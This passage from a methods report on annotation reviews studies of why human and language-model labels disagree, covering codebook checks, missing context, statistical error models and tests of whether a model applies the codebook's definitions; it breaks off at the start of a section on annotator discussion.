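A project can also ask a model to judge its own reasons, but a fluent reason from a model is weak evidence that its label is defensible, because models produce reasons very easily. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) asked four Llama and Qwen models to explain each possible label for the same 500 pairs, and told them that they could decline if a label had no reasonable justification. Three of the models explained all three labels for practically every pair. The fourth explained 2.87 labels per pair on average, compared with the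 1.76 that people had given.

The models then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each explanation supported its label. Their average scores were between 0.71 and 0.85 when they were shown one explanation at a time, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.73 when they were shown all of their own explanations for a pair together. Dropping low-scoring explanations also brought the mix of labels closer to the choices of 100 crowdworkers, up to a cut-off of about 0.8. Above that the match got worse, and Zuo and colleagues warn that a very strict cut-off may discard correct information. Current models may be better at rejecting bad reasons, but it still takes little extra work to show a model the best case for "toxic" next to the best case for "not toxic" before asking whether it would keep its label.

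### Comparing each label with the codebook

People and models can both stand by a label that breaks the rules, so a reviewer next checks whether the relevant rule supports giving that label to the text. Ideally, the reviewer doesn't know whether a person or the model chose the label.

This check can show that the human labels are wrong. In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant*, Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared existing human labels with those from Muse, a tool from the research organisation RAND that uses language models to label interviews and posts. They used two datasets, Reddit posts about dieting and eating disorders and interviews about sustainability. Two experienced qualitative researchers on the team then looked for the causes of a sample of mismatches. A mismatch could have more than one cause.

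| Cause of the mismatch | Muse added a label to a Reddit post | Muse left out a label on a Reddit post | Muse added a label to an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human label departed from the codebook | 66% | 74% | 96% |
| The codebook was too vague | 80% | 71% | 18% |
| The cut-off for Muse's confidence score was badly placed | 24% | 16% | 2% |
| The models made an error with no clear explanation | 35% | 17% | 2% |

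Each column covers 50 mismatches. Muse left out only three labels on the interviews, too few for a percentage. An ordinary accuracy score would have counted all these mismatches against the models.

The table is strong evidence that human labels are often at fault, but I would not rely on the exact percentages. The two researchers could see the models' reasoning and confidence scores but had no explanations from the original annotators. They also belonged to the team evaluating the tool. When they first coded the causes independently, their average kappa was only 0.11. It rose to 0.91 after several meetings, but another pair of reviewers might not reach the same consensus.

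The causes of disagreement are also hard to separate. The Reddit codebook defined "thinspiration" as a drive for thinness or a wish to be thinner, and "weight loss" as "body weight loss". A post about losing weight to be thin seems to fit both. If an annotator used only one label, a reviewer could blame the annotator, the codebook or both.

Finally, the sample contained only mismatches, so the 66% does not mean that two thirds of all human labels were wrong. It also excludes mistakes that people and the models both made.

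Matveyenko and colleagues also found that the rate of mismatches rose modestly over roughly the last fifth of the Reddit posts. Annotators may have grown tired or gradually changed how they used the labels. This explanation assumes that the posts were labelled in file order and that the later ones were no harder. A project that records when each person labelled each item can check for such changes directly.

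Sometimes annotators follow a rule that the model was not given. In a set of tweets about Catalan independence, annotators had to choose exactly one label for each tweet: in favour, against or neutral. Muse initially considered each label separately, so it could not apply this rule. For labels with rules of this kind, its kappa was 0.18 higher on average when it could choose among all the options together. The remedy was to give the model the missing rule, not to relabel the tweets.

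#### Vague rules and overlapping categories

A codebook can be unclear in two ways that need different repairs. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell them apart by breaking categories into smaller questions. The task was to label sentences from companies' commercial documents by the kind of benefit they offered a buyer: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, or obligation and safety. A fourth category covered sentences with no persuasive value. Domain experts wrote three yes-or-no criteria for each persuasive category, and five language models applied all nine to 4,699 sentences.

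Some criteria had unclear boundaries. Among sentences that at least one of the five models labeled as stating a mandatory requirement, the models split three to two on 38.2%, and all five applied the label to only 20.1%. The criterion did not specify whether "mandatory" meant legally, contractually or operationally required, which a better definition could fix.

A better definition would help less with another of their examples, in which a seller promises that its software will automate data processing so the customer's staff can concentrate on strategy. The promised benefit is efficiency, but the staff may also enjoy their work more, and the customer may make fewer errors that break data rules. Annotators can agree on all these benefits and still choose different labels, because the task allows only one. They need a rule about which benefit takes priority, or permission to give several labels.

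Among sentences where the models found any persuasive category, 44.6% had at least two. This count is generous, since a category was included if one model answered yes on one criterion. But human experts also had trouble separating performance from user experience. Five experts labelled 389 of the sentences and split between those two categories on 37.5% of the sentences with a persuasive category, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the other two pairs. The models therefore helped find where the categories overlap, even though nobody treated their answers as correct.

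A team could break up the game comment in a similar way by asking whether it criticises a player's skill, whether the two players seem to be friends, and whether the target seems upset. If the person and the model disagree about whether the players are friends, they may need to see more of the chat. If they agree on all three questions but still choose different labels, the codebook probably lacks a rule for combining the answers.

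### Supplying missing context

When a label depends on a fact that the annotators had to guess, the team should give the human annotators and the model the same extra material and ask them to label the item again. It should also keep the original labels so it can see which ones change, because a changed label is the evidence that missing context was the problem.

Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, looked for the causes of disagreement in a task that gave people little context. Crowdworkers had read pairs of neighbouring sentences and picked the connecting word that best fitted between them, such as "because". The researchers examined 300 of these labels, from three workers who had each labelled the same 100 pairs:

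| What the researchers found | Share of the 300 labels |
|---|---|
| The label matched at least one other worker's | 35% |
| The text was ambiguous | 31% |
| The sentence structure was complex | 10% |
| A worker had missed or given less weight to a subtle cue | 5% |
| The researchers could not justify the label | 11% |
| The design of the task discouraged a suitable answer | 8% |

Ambiguity explained nearly three times as many labels as clear mistakes did, but Yung and colleagues count missing context as a kind of ambiguity. In a passage from a novel, the narrator wonders why a man who is always looking for a scoop is so fascinated by one particular case, then adds in the next sentence that he and a woman called Vinca had never been close. The workers saw only a sentence or two on either side, while someone who had read the novel might know how the two facts relate. The 31% therefore probably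 includes some disagreements that more context would resolve.

More context would be less likely to help with another of their examples. A man lowers a carriage window, and in the next sentence heavy rain is falling and he shows his annoyance at having no umbrella. One worker focused on the rain and read the relation as a contrast, in which the man opened the window even though it was raining. Another considered the whole sentence and thought the two events simply happened at the same time. Both workers had the relevant facts but gave weight to different parts of the sentence.

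The study also shows that a mistake can look like a valid reading. Some workers tended to choose "no direct relation" when a pair was difficult. That label is sometimes correct, so a reviewer who sees only the label can't tell whether the worker chose it after careful thought or to avoid the question. The researchers had to infer each worker's reasoning afterwards, and they accept that the line between error and ambiguity may be blurred in this task. A separate "I can't tell" option would help, although they worry that crowdworkers might misuse an option to skip hard items.

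Task design caused a different problem. One pair of sentences supported a conditional reading, but the connecting word for that relation sounded unnatural between them. Workers who understood the relation may have avoided the right answer because it sounded wrong. Anyone reviewing toxicity disputes should likewise check whether the labels let annotators express what they thought.

### Looking for patterns in what remains

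Disagreements that remain after these checks may still have an ordinary explanation, such as an annotator who calls almost everything toxic or a model that consistently applies its own definition of toxicity. These causes are easier to see across many items than in a single comment.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out a statistical model for this purpose, based on the way survey researchers study errors in people's answers. Their basic version gives each annotator an underlying tendency to choose the correct label:

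tendency = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the item's true label, β is how difficult the item is for everyone, ρ is the annotator's general habits, and σ is temporary noise, such as tiredness. For tasks where people may have different but valid standards, Chew and colleagues replace μ with μ + δ, where δ is the stable difference between this annotator's reading of this item and the shared reading.

If everyone struggles to label "you are awful at this" because the tone is unclear, β captures that difficulty. A player who is strict about every kind of comment has an unusual ρ. A player who labels most comments as others do, but consistently regards insults about skill as harmless, has an unusual δ for those comments. A team needs repeated judgements from the same person to distinguish a stable reading of an item (δ) from a temporary lapse (σ).

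They tested the model on the data from *VariErr NLI*, and the results depended heavily on what counted as an error. When an error meant departing from the group's consensus, differences between items mattered more than differences between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30). When it meant later rejecting one's own label, differences between annotators were large (1.19) and those between items almost disappeared (0.05). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a label that departed from the consensus, but lower odds of a label that its own author rejected. People seem to have stood by their readings of ambiguous sentences even when others disagreed. (The measure of ambiguity came from the labels themselves, so the first of these results is partly circular.)

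Chew and colleagues then estimated how likely one annotator was to accept another's explanation. Converted from log-odds into percentages, their results are as follows:

| Source of variation | Chance of acceptance, one standard deviation below and above average |
|---|---|
| How strict the judge is | 76% to 97% |
| The item | 78% to 96% |
| The particular pairing of author and judge | 86% to 94% |

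Some people accepted one another's reasoning more readily than their general strictness would predict, so the pairing matters. Chew and colleagues conclude that a model of individual truths fits the task better than a model of a single shared truth.

I think this evidence is suggestive at best. The largest effect is how strict people were as judges, which need not reflect a different reading of the sentences. The effect of pairings is more relevant, but it is the smallest of the three, and because some people judged their own explanations, a preference for their own work would contribute to it. There were also only four annotators. Chew and colleagues themselves note that two people can agree consistently because they share a shortcut or had the same training, and they treat such patterns as evidence of valid variation rather than proof.

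The same design could include a model as another annotator, run repeatedly to estimate its noise. If its toxicity ratings for insults about skill were all higher, or all lower, than nearly everyone else's, the team should suspect that they reflected a different definition of toxicity. If it differed on a few scattered comments where people also disagreed, ordinary ambiguity would be a more likely explanation.

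### Estimating how much of the error comes from the task

Reviewing individual items takes time. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a quick way to estimate how much a better model or prompt could help on tasks with ordered labels. They classify a model's errors by type and by source.

The type of error depends on its distance from the gold label. If a comment's gold label is 3 on a five-point toxicity scale, a model that answers 2 or 4 makes a *boundary error*, because it chose a neighbouring level. An answer of 1 or 5 is a *conceptual error*, which Xu and colleagues regard as a sign of a deeper misunderstanding. The distinction is useful because confusing mild with moderate toxicity will usually do less damage to a study than confusing harmless comments with severe abuse.

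The source is either the task or the model. *Task-inherent* errors come from ambiguity that affects people too, while *model-specific* errors come from the model's own limitations. To estimate the split, a team gives the model's instructions to people who did not help to create the gold labels, and measures how often they depart from those labels. If h is the human error rate and m is the model's rate for the same type of error, then:

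- task-inherent error = h / (h + m) × m
- model-specific error = m − task-inherent error

Suppose people make boundary errors on 20% of items and the model makes them on 30%. The task-inherent part of the model's error rate is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30) × 0.30 = 0.12, and the model-specific part is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. Per 100 items, the team would attribute 12 of the model's 30 boundary errors to the task and 18 to the model. It would repeat the calculation for conceptual errors.

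#### The test on four education tasks

Xu and colleagues tried the method on four public datasets, with 150 items from each:

| Dataset | Task | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom | Classify learning objectives by the kind of thinking they require | 6 |
| MathDial | Classify a tutor's teaching moves | 4 |
| Uptake | Rate how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said | 3 |
| GUG | Rate the grammar of sentences by second-language learners | 4 |

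Two graduate students in education provided the human error rates. To minimize careless mistakes, they had a tutorial, worked independently without a time limit and took breaks. Each labelled 40 items per task. Xu and colleagues report results for 20 items and found similar patterns with 30 and 40.

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-5, giving both only the codebook. GPT-5 was more accurate on every task. According to the formula, nearly all of the improvement came from fewer model-specific errors, while task-inherent error changed by less than 1% on each task. Better prompts had a similar effect, whether they used worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, votes among five answers, or tuning on up to 300 labelled items. They conclude that task-inherent error limits what prompting can achieve, and that a team can estimate this limit cheaply before spending money on improvements.

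The students ranked the tasks by how blurred the neighbouring levels were and by how hard it was to tell distant levels apart, and their rankings matched the errors they had made. The two types of error, boundary and conceptual, may also call for different remedies. Uptake, where people often made boundary errors, improved substantially after prompt tuning with 200 more labelled examples, while MathDial, where the students' errors were mostly conceptual, hardly improved. This pattern is plausible, but the evidence comes from two annotators and four tasks.

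The number of levels in a scale also affects how errors are classified. On a three-level scale such as Uptake's, an item whose gold label is in the middle can never produce a conceptual error, because every other label is next to it. The high share of boundary errors on that task may therefore partly reflect the short scale. Teaching moves also may not have a natural order, and without one the distance between two labels means little.

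#### Why the formula cannot identify valid readings

The formula has a more basic problem. The table below is this report's calculation, not the paper's. It keeps the human boundary error rate at 20% and changes only the model's rate.

| Model's error rate | Task-inherent part | Model-specific part |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| 30% | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
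| 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the model is exactly as accurate as people, the formula still classifies half of the model's errors as model-specific, even if the model and the people chose the same label on every item. At an error rate of 10%, the model makes half as many errors as people, but the formula still classifies a third of the model's errors as model-specific.

The task-inherent part can't be a fixed limit on performance, because it also shrinks as the model improves, even though the texts, the codebook and the people haven't changed. It changes slowly in the upper rows, which may help to explain the comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-5. When the model's error rate falls from 40% to 30%, the formula attributes 8.7 of the 10 points to fewer model-specific errors and only 1.3 to the task, whatever the real reason for the improvement. The stability that Xu and colleagues observed is thus weak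 evidence that the method has found something permanent about the task.

Overall rates also can't show whether people and the model erred on the same items. Suppose that among 100 comments, people depart from the gold label on 20 and the model on 30. The model's 30 errors might include all 20 of the people's errors or none of them, and the formula gives 12 and 18 in both cases. A team with human and model labels for the same items should compare them item by item and check whether both chose the same alternative label.

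Small samples add uncertainty. If one person mislabels four of 20 items, their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%.

Finally, every rate depends on the gold labels. If a gold label breaks the codebook, as many human labels in the Muse study seem to have done, the person and the model can both be marked wrong for following the codebook. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a reliable ground truth and that one may not exist for complex concepts. I would use their distinction between near and distant errors to decide which disputes to read first, but not the formula to decide how many are legitimate.

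### Using a model to look for mistakes

A team with thousands of labels may want a model to pick out likely mistakes for people to review. Models can do this well enough to be useful, but they also flag many defensible labels.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues had GPT-4, now an old model, score the explanations that people had given for their labels, then ranked all 878 labels by how suspicious the scores made them. Of the top 100, 46 were labels that the annotators who gave them had rejected. There would have been about 15 in a random 100, and there were 47 in the top 100 when labels were ranked by the other annotators' votes. But at least 43 of the other 54 labels in GPT-4's top 100 were valid labels for sentence pairs with more than one valid label. Deleting all 100 would have discarded more defensible labels than mistakes.

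Unpopularity was an even worse guide to which labels were errors. When the labels were ranked by how few of 100 crowdworkers had chosen them, only 35 of the top 100 were errors. The people who had given the other 65 still stood by at least one of their explanations.

One way to protect unusual readings is to ask whether a label is reasonable rather than whether it is the model's first choice. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a label as reasonable if someone who would have labelled the item differently can still reach it by valid reasoning. The paper's method, *label-in-a-haystack prompting*, tests for this indirectly. The prompt shows a model some labelled examples, including the text it is then asked to label. The model could copy the existing label, and if it gives a different one, the method flags the item.

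The idea is that a model will usually copy a label it finds fairly plausible, even if it would have chosen a different one. Simply comparing human labels with the model's own choices would count every difference of opinion as an error.

The tests of the method mainly covered emotions and moral values in short texts. The more capable models copied people's labels much more often than they copied random labels. They also copied labels from different annotators at similarly high rates, including annotators who often disagreed with one another. This suggests that the method can tolerate more than one reading. But rejecting random labels is easier than catching real mistakes, which tend to be more plausible.

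In a further check, six colleagues judged whether some of the labels were reasonable. Their judgements agreed with the flags from GPT-4 and GPT-4o well beyond chance, but not with those from GPT-3.5 or Llama-3 70B. All six were male student researchers aged 20 to 28. If a label reflected an experience none of them shared, they might have judged it unreasonable for the same reason the model flagged it.

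The main objection to using a model to detect errors is that a reading can be rare in the model's training data and unfamiliar to the reviewers, yet correct for the people the project wants to represent. Chochlakis and colleagues found a sign of this problem in texts containing reclaimed slurs, where the right label depends on whether the writer belongs to the group concerned. The models handled labels better when they assumed the writer was an outsider than when they assumed the writer was a member of the group, and the researchers urge "immense caution" in sensitive settings.

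They also used the method to replace suspicious labels, then trained a small classifier on the results. Its F1 score rose slightly, from 0.652 to 0.653 on one emotion dataset and from 0.689 to 0.692 on another, but only when they had replaced labels in the test data as well. When they changed only the training data, the scores fell to 0.642 and 0.680. The replacements may have made the labels more uniform without making them better.

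Chochlakis and colleagues recommend showing a flagged item to its original annotator again later, instead of always accepting the model's alternative. The annotator should see it among unflagged items and without the model's label. The team should also compare how often the model flags labels from different groups of annotators. If the model flags labels from players who have faced abuse at twice the rate for other players, and the first group stands by its labels on a second look, the model has probably found a minority reading.

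## Checking whether the model applies a different concept

A model can label consistently and give a reason each time, yet apply a different concept from the one the codebook defines. Suppose a support forum's codebook counts a reply as empathetic only if it acknowledges what the other person feels, but the model counts any warm, polite reply. Most replies that acknowledge feelings are also warm, so the model will usually agree with people. But in every run it will disagree with them about replies like "Welcome to the forum! Here are five tips for sleeping better".

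When a model applies a different concept from the one the task specifies, its label answers the wrong question, even if models can have readings of their own. The resulting disagreement looks much like a second valid reading because it is stable and systematic, and the model defends it fluently. A project therefore has to find out which concept the model is applying before it keeps the model's label as an alternative.

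### Comparing the model's definition with the codebook

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez studied this problem with nine models and five toxicity datasets covering Twitter posts, game chat, Fox News comments and a general forum. Each dataset had its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive. The models included GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

Their measure, *Definition-Specific Familiarity* (DSF), estimates how close a model's own idea of a label is to the dataset's definition:

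1. Ask the model to describe in its own words what content qualifies as, for example, hate speech, without showing it the dataset's definition.
2. Use a sentence encoder, a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to convert both the description and the dataset's definition into vectors.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is higher when the texts are closer in meaning.
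4. Repeat the calculation with six different encoders and average the results.

If m is the vector for the model's description and d is the vector for the dataset's definition, each encoder gives:

DSF = (m · d) / (‖m‖ × ‖d‖)

DSF correlated with accuracy at 0.74 overall, but some datasets were both easier to label and closer to the models' own ideas. Casanova and colleagues therefore removed the average differences between datasets to test whether, on the same dataset, models with a closer definition also labelled more accurately. The resulting *partial correlation* was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62) across 54 pairs of models and datasets, including a sixth dataset added as a check. Three measures of how well the models had memorised the texts were not positively related to accuracy.

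A partial correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy, so DSF is a useful warning sign but a poor basis for judging individual labels. The correlation also doesn't show that better definitions cause more accurate labels, since a more capable model may produce both. Cosine similarity can miss important details, because "insults about skill count" and "insults about skill do not count" share nearly all their words, so someone on the project should read the model's definition as well as score it.

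### What extra information corrects

The nine models first labelled the comments without a definition and averaged 80.3% accuracy. Giving them the right definition changed 11.3% of the labels but raised average accuracy only to 82.0%. Because there were two possible labels, these figures imply that the definition corrected about 6.5 labels per 100 comments and made about 4.8 correct ones wrong.

The study's overall correction rate of 34.8% includes prompts with deliberately mismatched definitions, which makes it harder to interpret. But the calculation above gives a similar figure for the right definition alone, since 6.5 is about a third of the original 19.7 errors. Models corrected 51.8% of their errors when their stated confidence had been between 0.6 and 0.7, but only 20.8% when it had been above 0.9.

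Repeated prompting did not help much either. Casanova and his co-authors took up to 100 errors for each of six models on each dataset. They first gave the model examples, then gave it the right definition, and finally asked it to reconsider. The models had corrected 7.5% of the errors after the first step, 16.3% after the second and 18.7% after the third. Their previous answers stayed in the context throughout, which may have made the models more likely to repeat them. A project testing a new definition should use a fresh session.

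Some of this resistance may come from the human labels. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, a study of emotion and morality tasks, suggests that merging the labels of annotators who disagree can add noise to the examples in a prompt. A model may fail to learn from such examples because their labels don't follow a consistent standard.

### What a mismatched definition changes

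Casanova and his co-authors also gave models definitions from other datasets. Narrow definitions, which covered only attacks on someone's identity, lowered the share of comments the models labeled toxic by 7 to 12 percentage points. Broad definitions, which covered rudeness in general, raised it by 9 to 13 points. On the Fox News comments, accuracy was 78.4% with a hate speech definition written for Twitter but 61.6% with one written for gaming.

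The models' confidence did not reveal when they were using the wrong definition. It averaged 88.1% with the right definitions and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong ones. The Fox News definition scored slightly higher when mismatched than the right definitions did (82.6% against 82.0%), but the comparison favours it because its average left out the Fox News comments, for which it was the right definition and which were among the hardest to label.

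A definition may mainly change how strict a model is, while the model continues to rank comments by its familiar idea of toxicity. This would explain why models kept so many of their errors yet responded to wrong definitions. The ranking scores fit this explanation. On a scale where 1 means ranking every toxic comment above every non-toxic one and 0.5 is chance, the models averaged 0.868 with no definition, 0.864 with the right one and 0.849 with the wrong ones. Similar scores do not prove that the rankings were the same, so a project still needs to check which individual labels changed.

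### Literal and pragmatic readings

A model's idea of a good interpretation can also differ from people's. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote one sentence per excerpt on what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, then scored all 3,560 interpretations.

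People rated a sample of 60, with three of four trained evaluators scoring each one for accuracy, nuance and coherence. Individual evaluators were only moderately consistent (0.49 to 0.55), but their averages were more reliable (0.74 to 0.78). Han and colleagues looked closely at the interpretations on which the human average and the judge's score were furthest apart. The excerpts here are shortened, as in the paper, and both scores are out of 5:

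| Excerpt | Model's interpretation | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | 4.89 | 2.00 |
| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker describes extensive experience as an educator | 2.22 | 5.00 |

The judge marked down the first interpretation for adding information that was "not explicitly stated", although most people would hear astonishment in "oh my god". Han and colleagues conclude that the judge favoured literal correspondence and adherence to the required format, while people favoured intended meaning and depth.

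Different instructions may explain part of this difference. In both examples, the judge scored "faithfulness", defined as whether the response stayed grounded in the context, while the evaluators' rubric rewarded subtleties "beyond the literal text". Even so, astonishment is well grounded in "oh my god", so the judge seems to have applied its criterion too literally. Literalness explains the second example less well, because the quoted words don't mention extensive experience and a strictly literal judge should have objected.

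Han and colleagues chose these examples because the scores were far apart, so the examples do not show how often such differences occur. A fairer test would give the judge and the evaluators the same rubric, with an explicit rule on whether to reward inferences about tone. If the judge still rejected "astonished", that would be much stronger evidence that it was applying a different concept.

### Languages and cultures

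Models may differ from human readings more in some languages than in others. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) compared models' emotion labels with human ones in seven languages. The scores below are for texts on which human annotators disagreed, and either of the two most common human labels counted as correct.

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
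| GPT-4o | 0.759 | 0.646 | 0.666 | 0.583 | 0.587 | 0.677 | 0.608 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.625 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 0.608 | 0.578 | 0.493 | 0.356 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.693 | 0.584 | 0.546 | 0.604 | 0.550 | 0.509 | 0.119 |

The paper concludes that models have not adequately learned non-Western emotional norms. Claude and Qwen did score poorly in Swahili, but Claude scored higher in Arabic and Chinese than in Spanish, and GPT-4o scored higher in Hindi than in Spanish, so the scores do not divide simply between Western and other languages. A low score may also mean that the model misunderstood the text, which a project can check by asking the model to paraphrase it. If the paraphrase is accurate and the model still chooses an emotion that native speakers reject, a difference in norms is more likely.

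Agreement among models cannot replace labels from native speakers. *NepPlural* (2026) had models assign personas to people in Nepali discussions of migration. Agreement between the models ranged from near chance to above the human level, depending only on the annotation procedure. Even when agreement was high, the models could systematically assign personas that native speakers did not, and only the native speakers' labels revealed this.

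Choosing a model from a different country may not help. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) placed ten models from the United States, Europe and China on a map of cultural values, and all of them fell in the half associated with self-expression. The paper attributes this partly to the test, a survey of ten questions in English. Prompt wording can also affect labels. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) found that models labelling Bangla hate speech were highly sensitive to minor changes in the instructions. A label that changes after a small rewording is weak evidence of a cultural reading.

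### What happens when definitions change places

A more direct way to test whether a model uses the codebook is to change the codebook. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, did this with three sets of political texts. They kept the definitions but attached each to a different label, so the definition of a march might appear under "rally". A model that followed the altered codebook would label marches "rally".

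Mistral-7B, a small older model, rarely did so across ten rearrangements of the definitions:

| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Gave another or invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

In a smaller test with one rearrangement, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, also kept the original label more often than it followed the new definition on all three datasets. When Mishra and colleagues trained two models on human labels, both became more accurate but also more likely to keep the original labels. Only one of the six combinations of model and dataset showed a reliable improvement in following the new definitions. A model trained on old labels may therefore keep applying the old codebook after a project revises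 it.

This is an extreme test because words like "rally" have ordinary meanings that conflict with the altered codebook. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested four small models on news about political events and also tried neutral names. With placeholders such as LABEL_1 in place of the usual names, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with the two main versions of the codebook. When the familiar names were attached to the wrong definitions, the scores fell to between 0.08 and 0.11. The models could evidently use the definitions, but much less well when a familiar name pointed elsewhere. (The altered prompts still contained some of the original names, so part of the drop may come from contradictory instructions.)

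He and colleagues also found that reversing the order of the entries in their detailed codebook changed 21.2% of the labels but barely affected accuracy. Researchers who change a definition and see a fifth of the labels change therefore can't assume that the new definition was responsible.

Model judges can be just as hard to redirect. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge assessed the same answers to health questions under a criterion and its reverse. It reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the failures may come from poor wording, although the researchers checked them.

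More explicit instructions can make a model less likely to apply its own concept. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that cheap and expensive judges gave exam answers similar scores when the rubric contained the official answer. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Subjective tasks rarely have an official answer, but a codebook can include decisions on typical borderline cases.

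### A definition-swap check

A team can combine these methods into a fairly small test. In the game example, the codebook counts insults about skill as toxic unless they are friendly teasing, and the team suspects the model is applying a hate speech definition instead.

1. **Ask for the model's definition.** In a fresh session without the codebook, ask what counts as toxic and what does not, including insults about skill. Repeat with different wording.
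2. **Compare it with the codebook.** Have a person list the kinds of comment on which the two definitions would give different labels.
3. **Choose the test comments.** Pick perhaps 50 whose labels should change if a hate speech definition replaces the codebook, and 50 whose labels should stay the same. People who know the community should decide this before they see the model's labels.
4. **Swap the definition.** Run the model with each definition in separate sessions and change nothing else. Use a neutral label name in a second pair of runs.
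5. **Measure ordinary instability.** Run the original codebook again, once unchanged and once with its entries in a different order.
6. **Add context.** Return to the original codebook and supply more of the chat.
7. **Record every label that moves.** Overall totals are not enough, because a model can label the right number of comments toxic but choose the wrong ones.

If the model changes 45 of the 50 labels that should change and two of the 50 that should not, it is clearly responding to the definition. If it changes 27 in the first group and 24 in the second, it is responding to something else or is unstable. If it changes four in the first and three in the second, it is still applying one concept, and the team can identify which one by comparing its labels with both definitions. A model that already applies the hate speech definition will hardly change its labels when the team supplies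 that definition.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Labels change where the new definition requires it and stay put elsewhere | The model can apply a supplied definition, so its disputed labels deserve a closer look |
| Labels match the hate speech definition under both sets of instructions | The model is answering a different question, and its stable dissent is not evidence of a valid reading |
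| Labels follow the definition only under a neutral name | The word "toxic" brings in an unwanted concept, so the project should consider using the neutral name |
| Reordering the codebook changes about as many labels as swapping the definition | The labels are too unstable to show which concept the model is applying |
| The disputed label changes when the model sees more of the chat | Missing context contributed to the disagreement |
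| The model refuses or points out a contradiction | It noticed the conflict, so the team should try a more plausible alternative definition |

A model may refuse to label items when the definitions contradict the labels' usual meanings, as GPT-4 did with sentence pairs in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025). Using two versions of a real policy avoids this problem. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a collection in which a new moderation policy changed the labels of 10,000 posts, so a model's labels for those posts should change too.

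Running a smaller version of the check with human annotators is also worthwhile, because people given only a short definition may apply their own instead. He and colleagues did not compare their models with human coders. If people and the model both ignore the new definition, the codebook's wording may be the problem.

A model can pass this check and still use its own concept where the codebook is silent. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a codebook for identifying politicians' claims of credit. The codebook did not say whether speakers claim credit when they describe a good outcome they helped bring about, and two models appeared to fill this gap in different ways. Neither model had broken a rule, so the project would have to decide whether to count such descriptions. Even a model that agrees with people may be using its own concept. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that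 a judge and a person can choose the same winner even though the rubric does not specify how to weigh conflicting criteria.

### Testing the model's stated reason

The check compares labels rather than explanations because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its label. Similarly, the model's description of toxicity from the first step may not reflect how it actually labels comments. Casanova and colleagues caution that how well such self-reports predict behaviour depends on the question and the conversation.

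Mishra and colleagues' results show how a model's explanation could mislead. They added similar, labelled texts to the prompt, which greatly improved Mistral's accuracy on two tasks. But taking the most common label among those texts, without a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the same improvement. A model given such examples could quote the codebook in its explanation even though its label mostly followed the examples.

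The rules a model cites can still help a team decide what to test. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. The models usually chose the same label, and when they did not, they tended to cite different rules. This suggests they applied the policy differently. If removing a cited rule changed a model's label, that would be stronger evidence that the rule mattered.

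Suppose the model labels "you are awful at this" non-toxic and cites the exception for friendly teasing. The team can delete that exception and run the model again, then restore the exception, delete the joke that came before the comment, and run it once more. If the label becomes toxic both times, and similar edits to irrelevant lines don't change it, the exception and the joke probably affected the label. If the label stays non-toxic both times, the explanation is not a reliable account of why the model chose it.

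## Trying to resolve the disagreement, and knowing when to stop

Suppose the model's label changes to toxic when the team deletes the exception or the joke. The model seems to be applying the gaming codebook, but with the full text restored, it still labels "you are awful at this" non-toxic and the person still labels it toxic. Each of the usual methods for settling the dispute can reveal something one side missed, but can also produce agreement when nobody has learned anything new.

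| Method | What it can settle | How it can produce false agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion between annotators | Overlooked details, false assumptions and misread rules | People give in to the majority or to the most persistent speaker |
| Codebook revision | Missing rules and vague boundaries | The new rule simply declares one reading correct |
| A second model as critic | Whether a label follows a written rule | The critic removes unusual but defensible labels |
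| Several models debating | Little, though it can produce arguments for people to check | Models switch to the majority's label |
| An expert ruling | Specialist facts, and what the author of a rule meant | One person's reading becomes the answer |

The team should save everyone's label and reason before it tries any of these.

### Discussion between annotators

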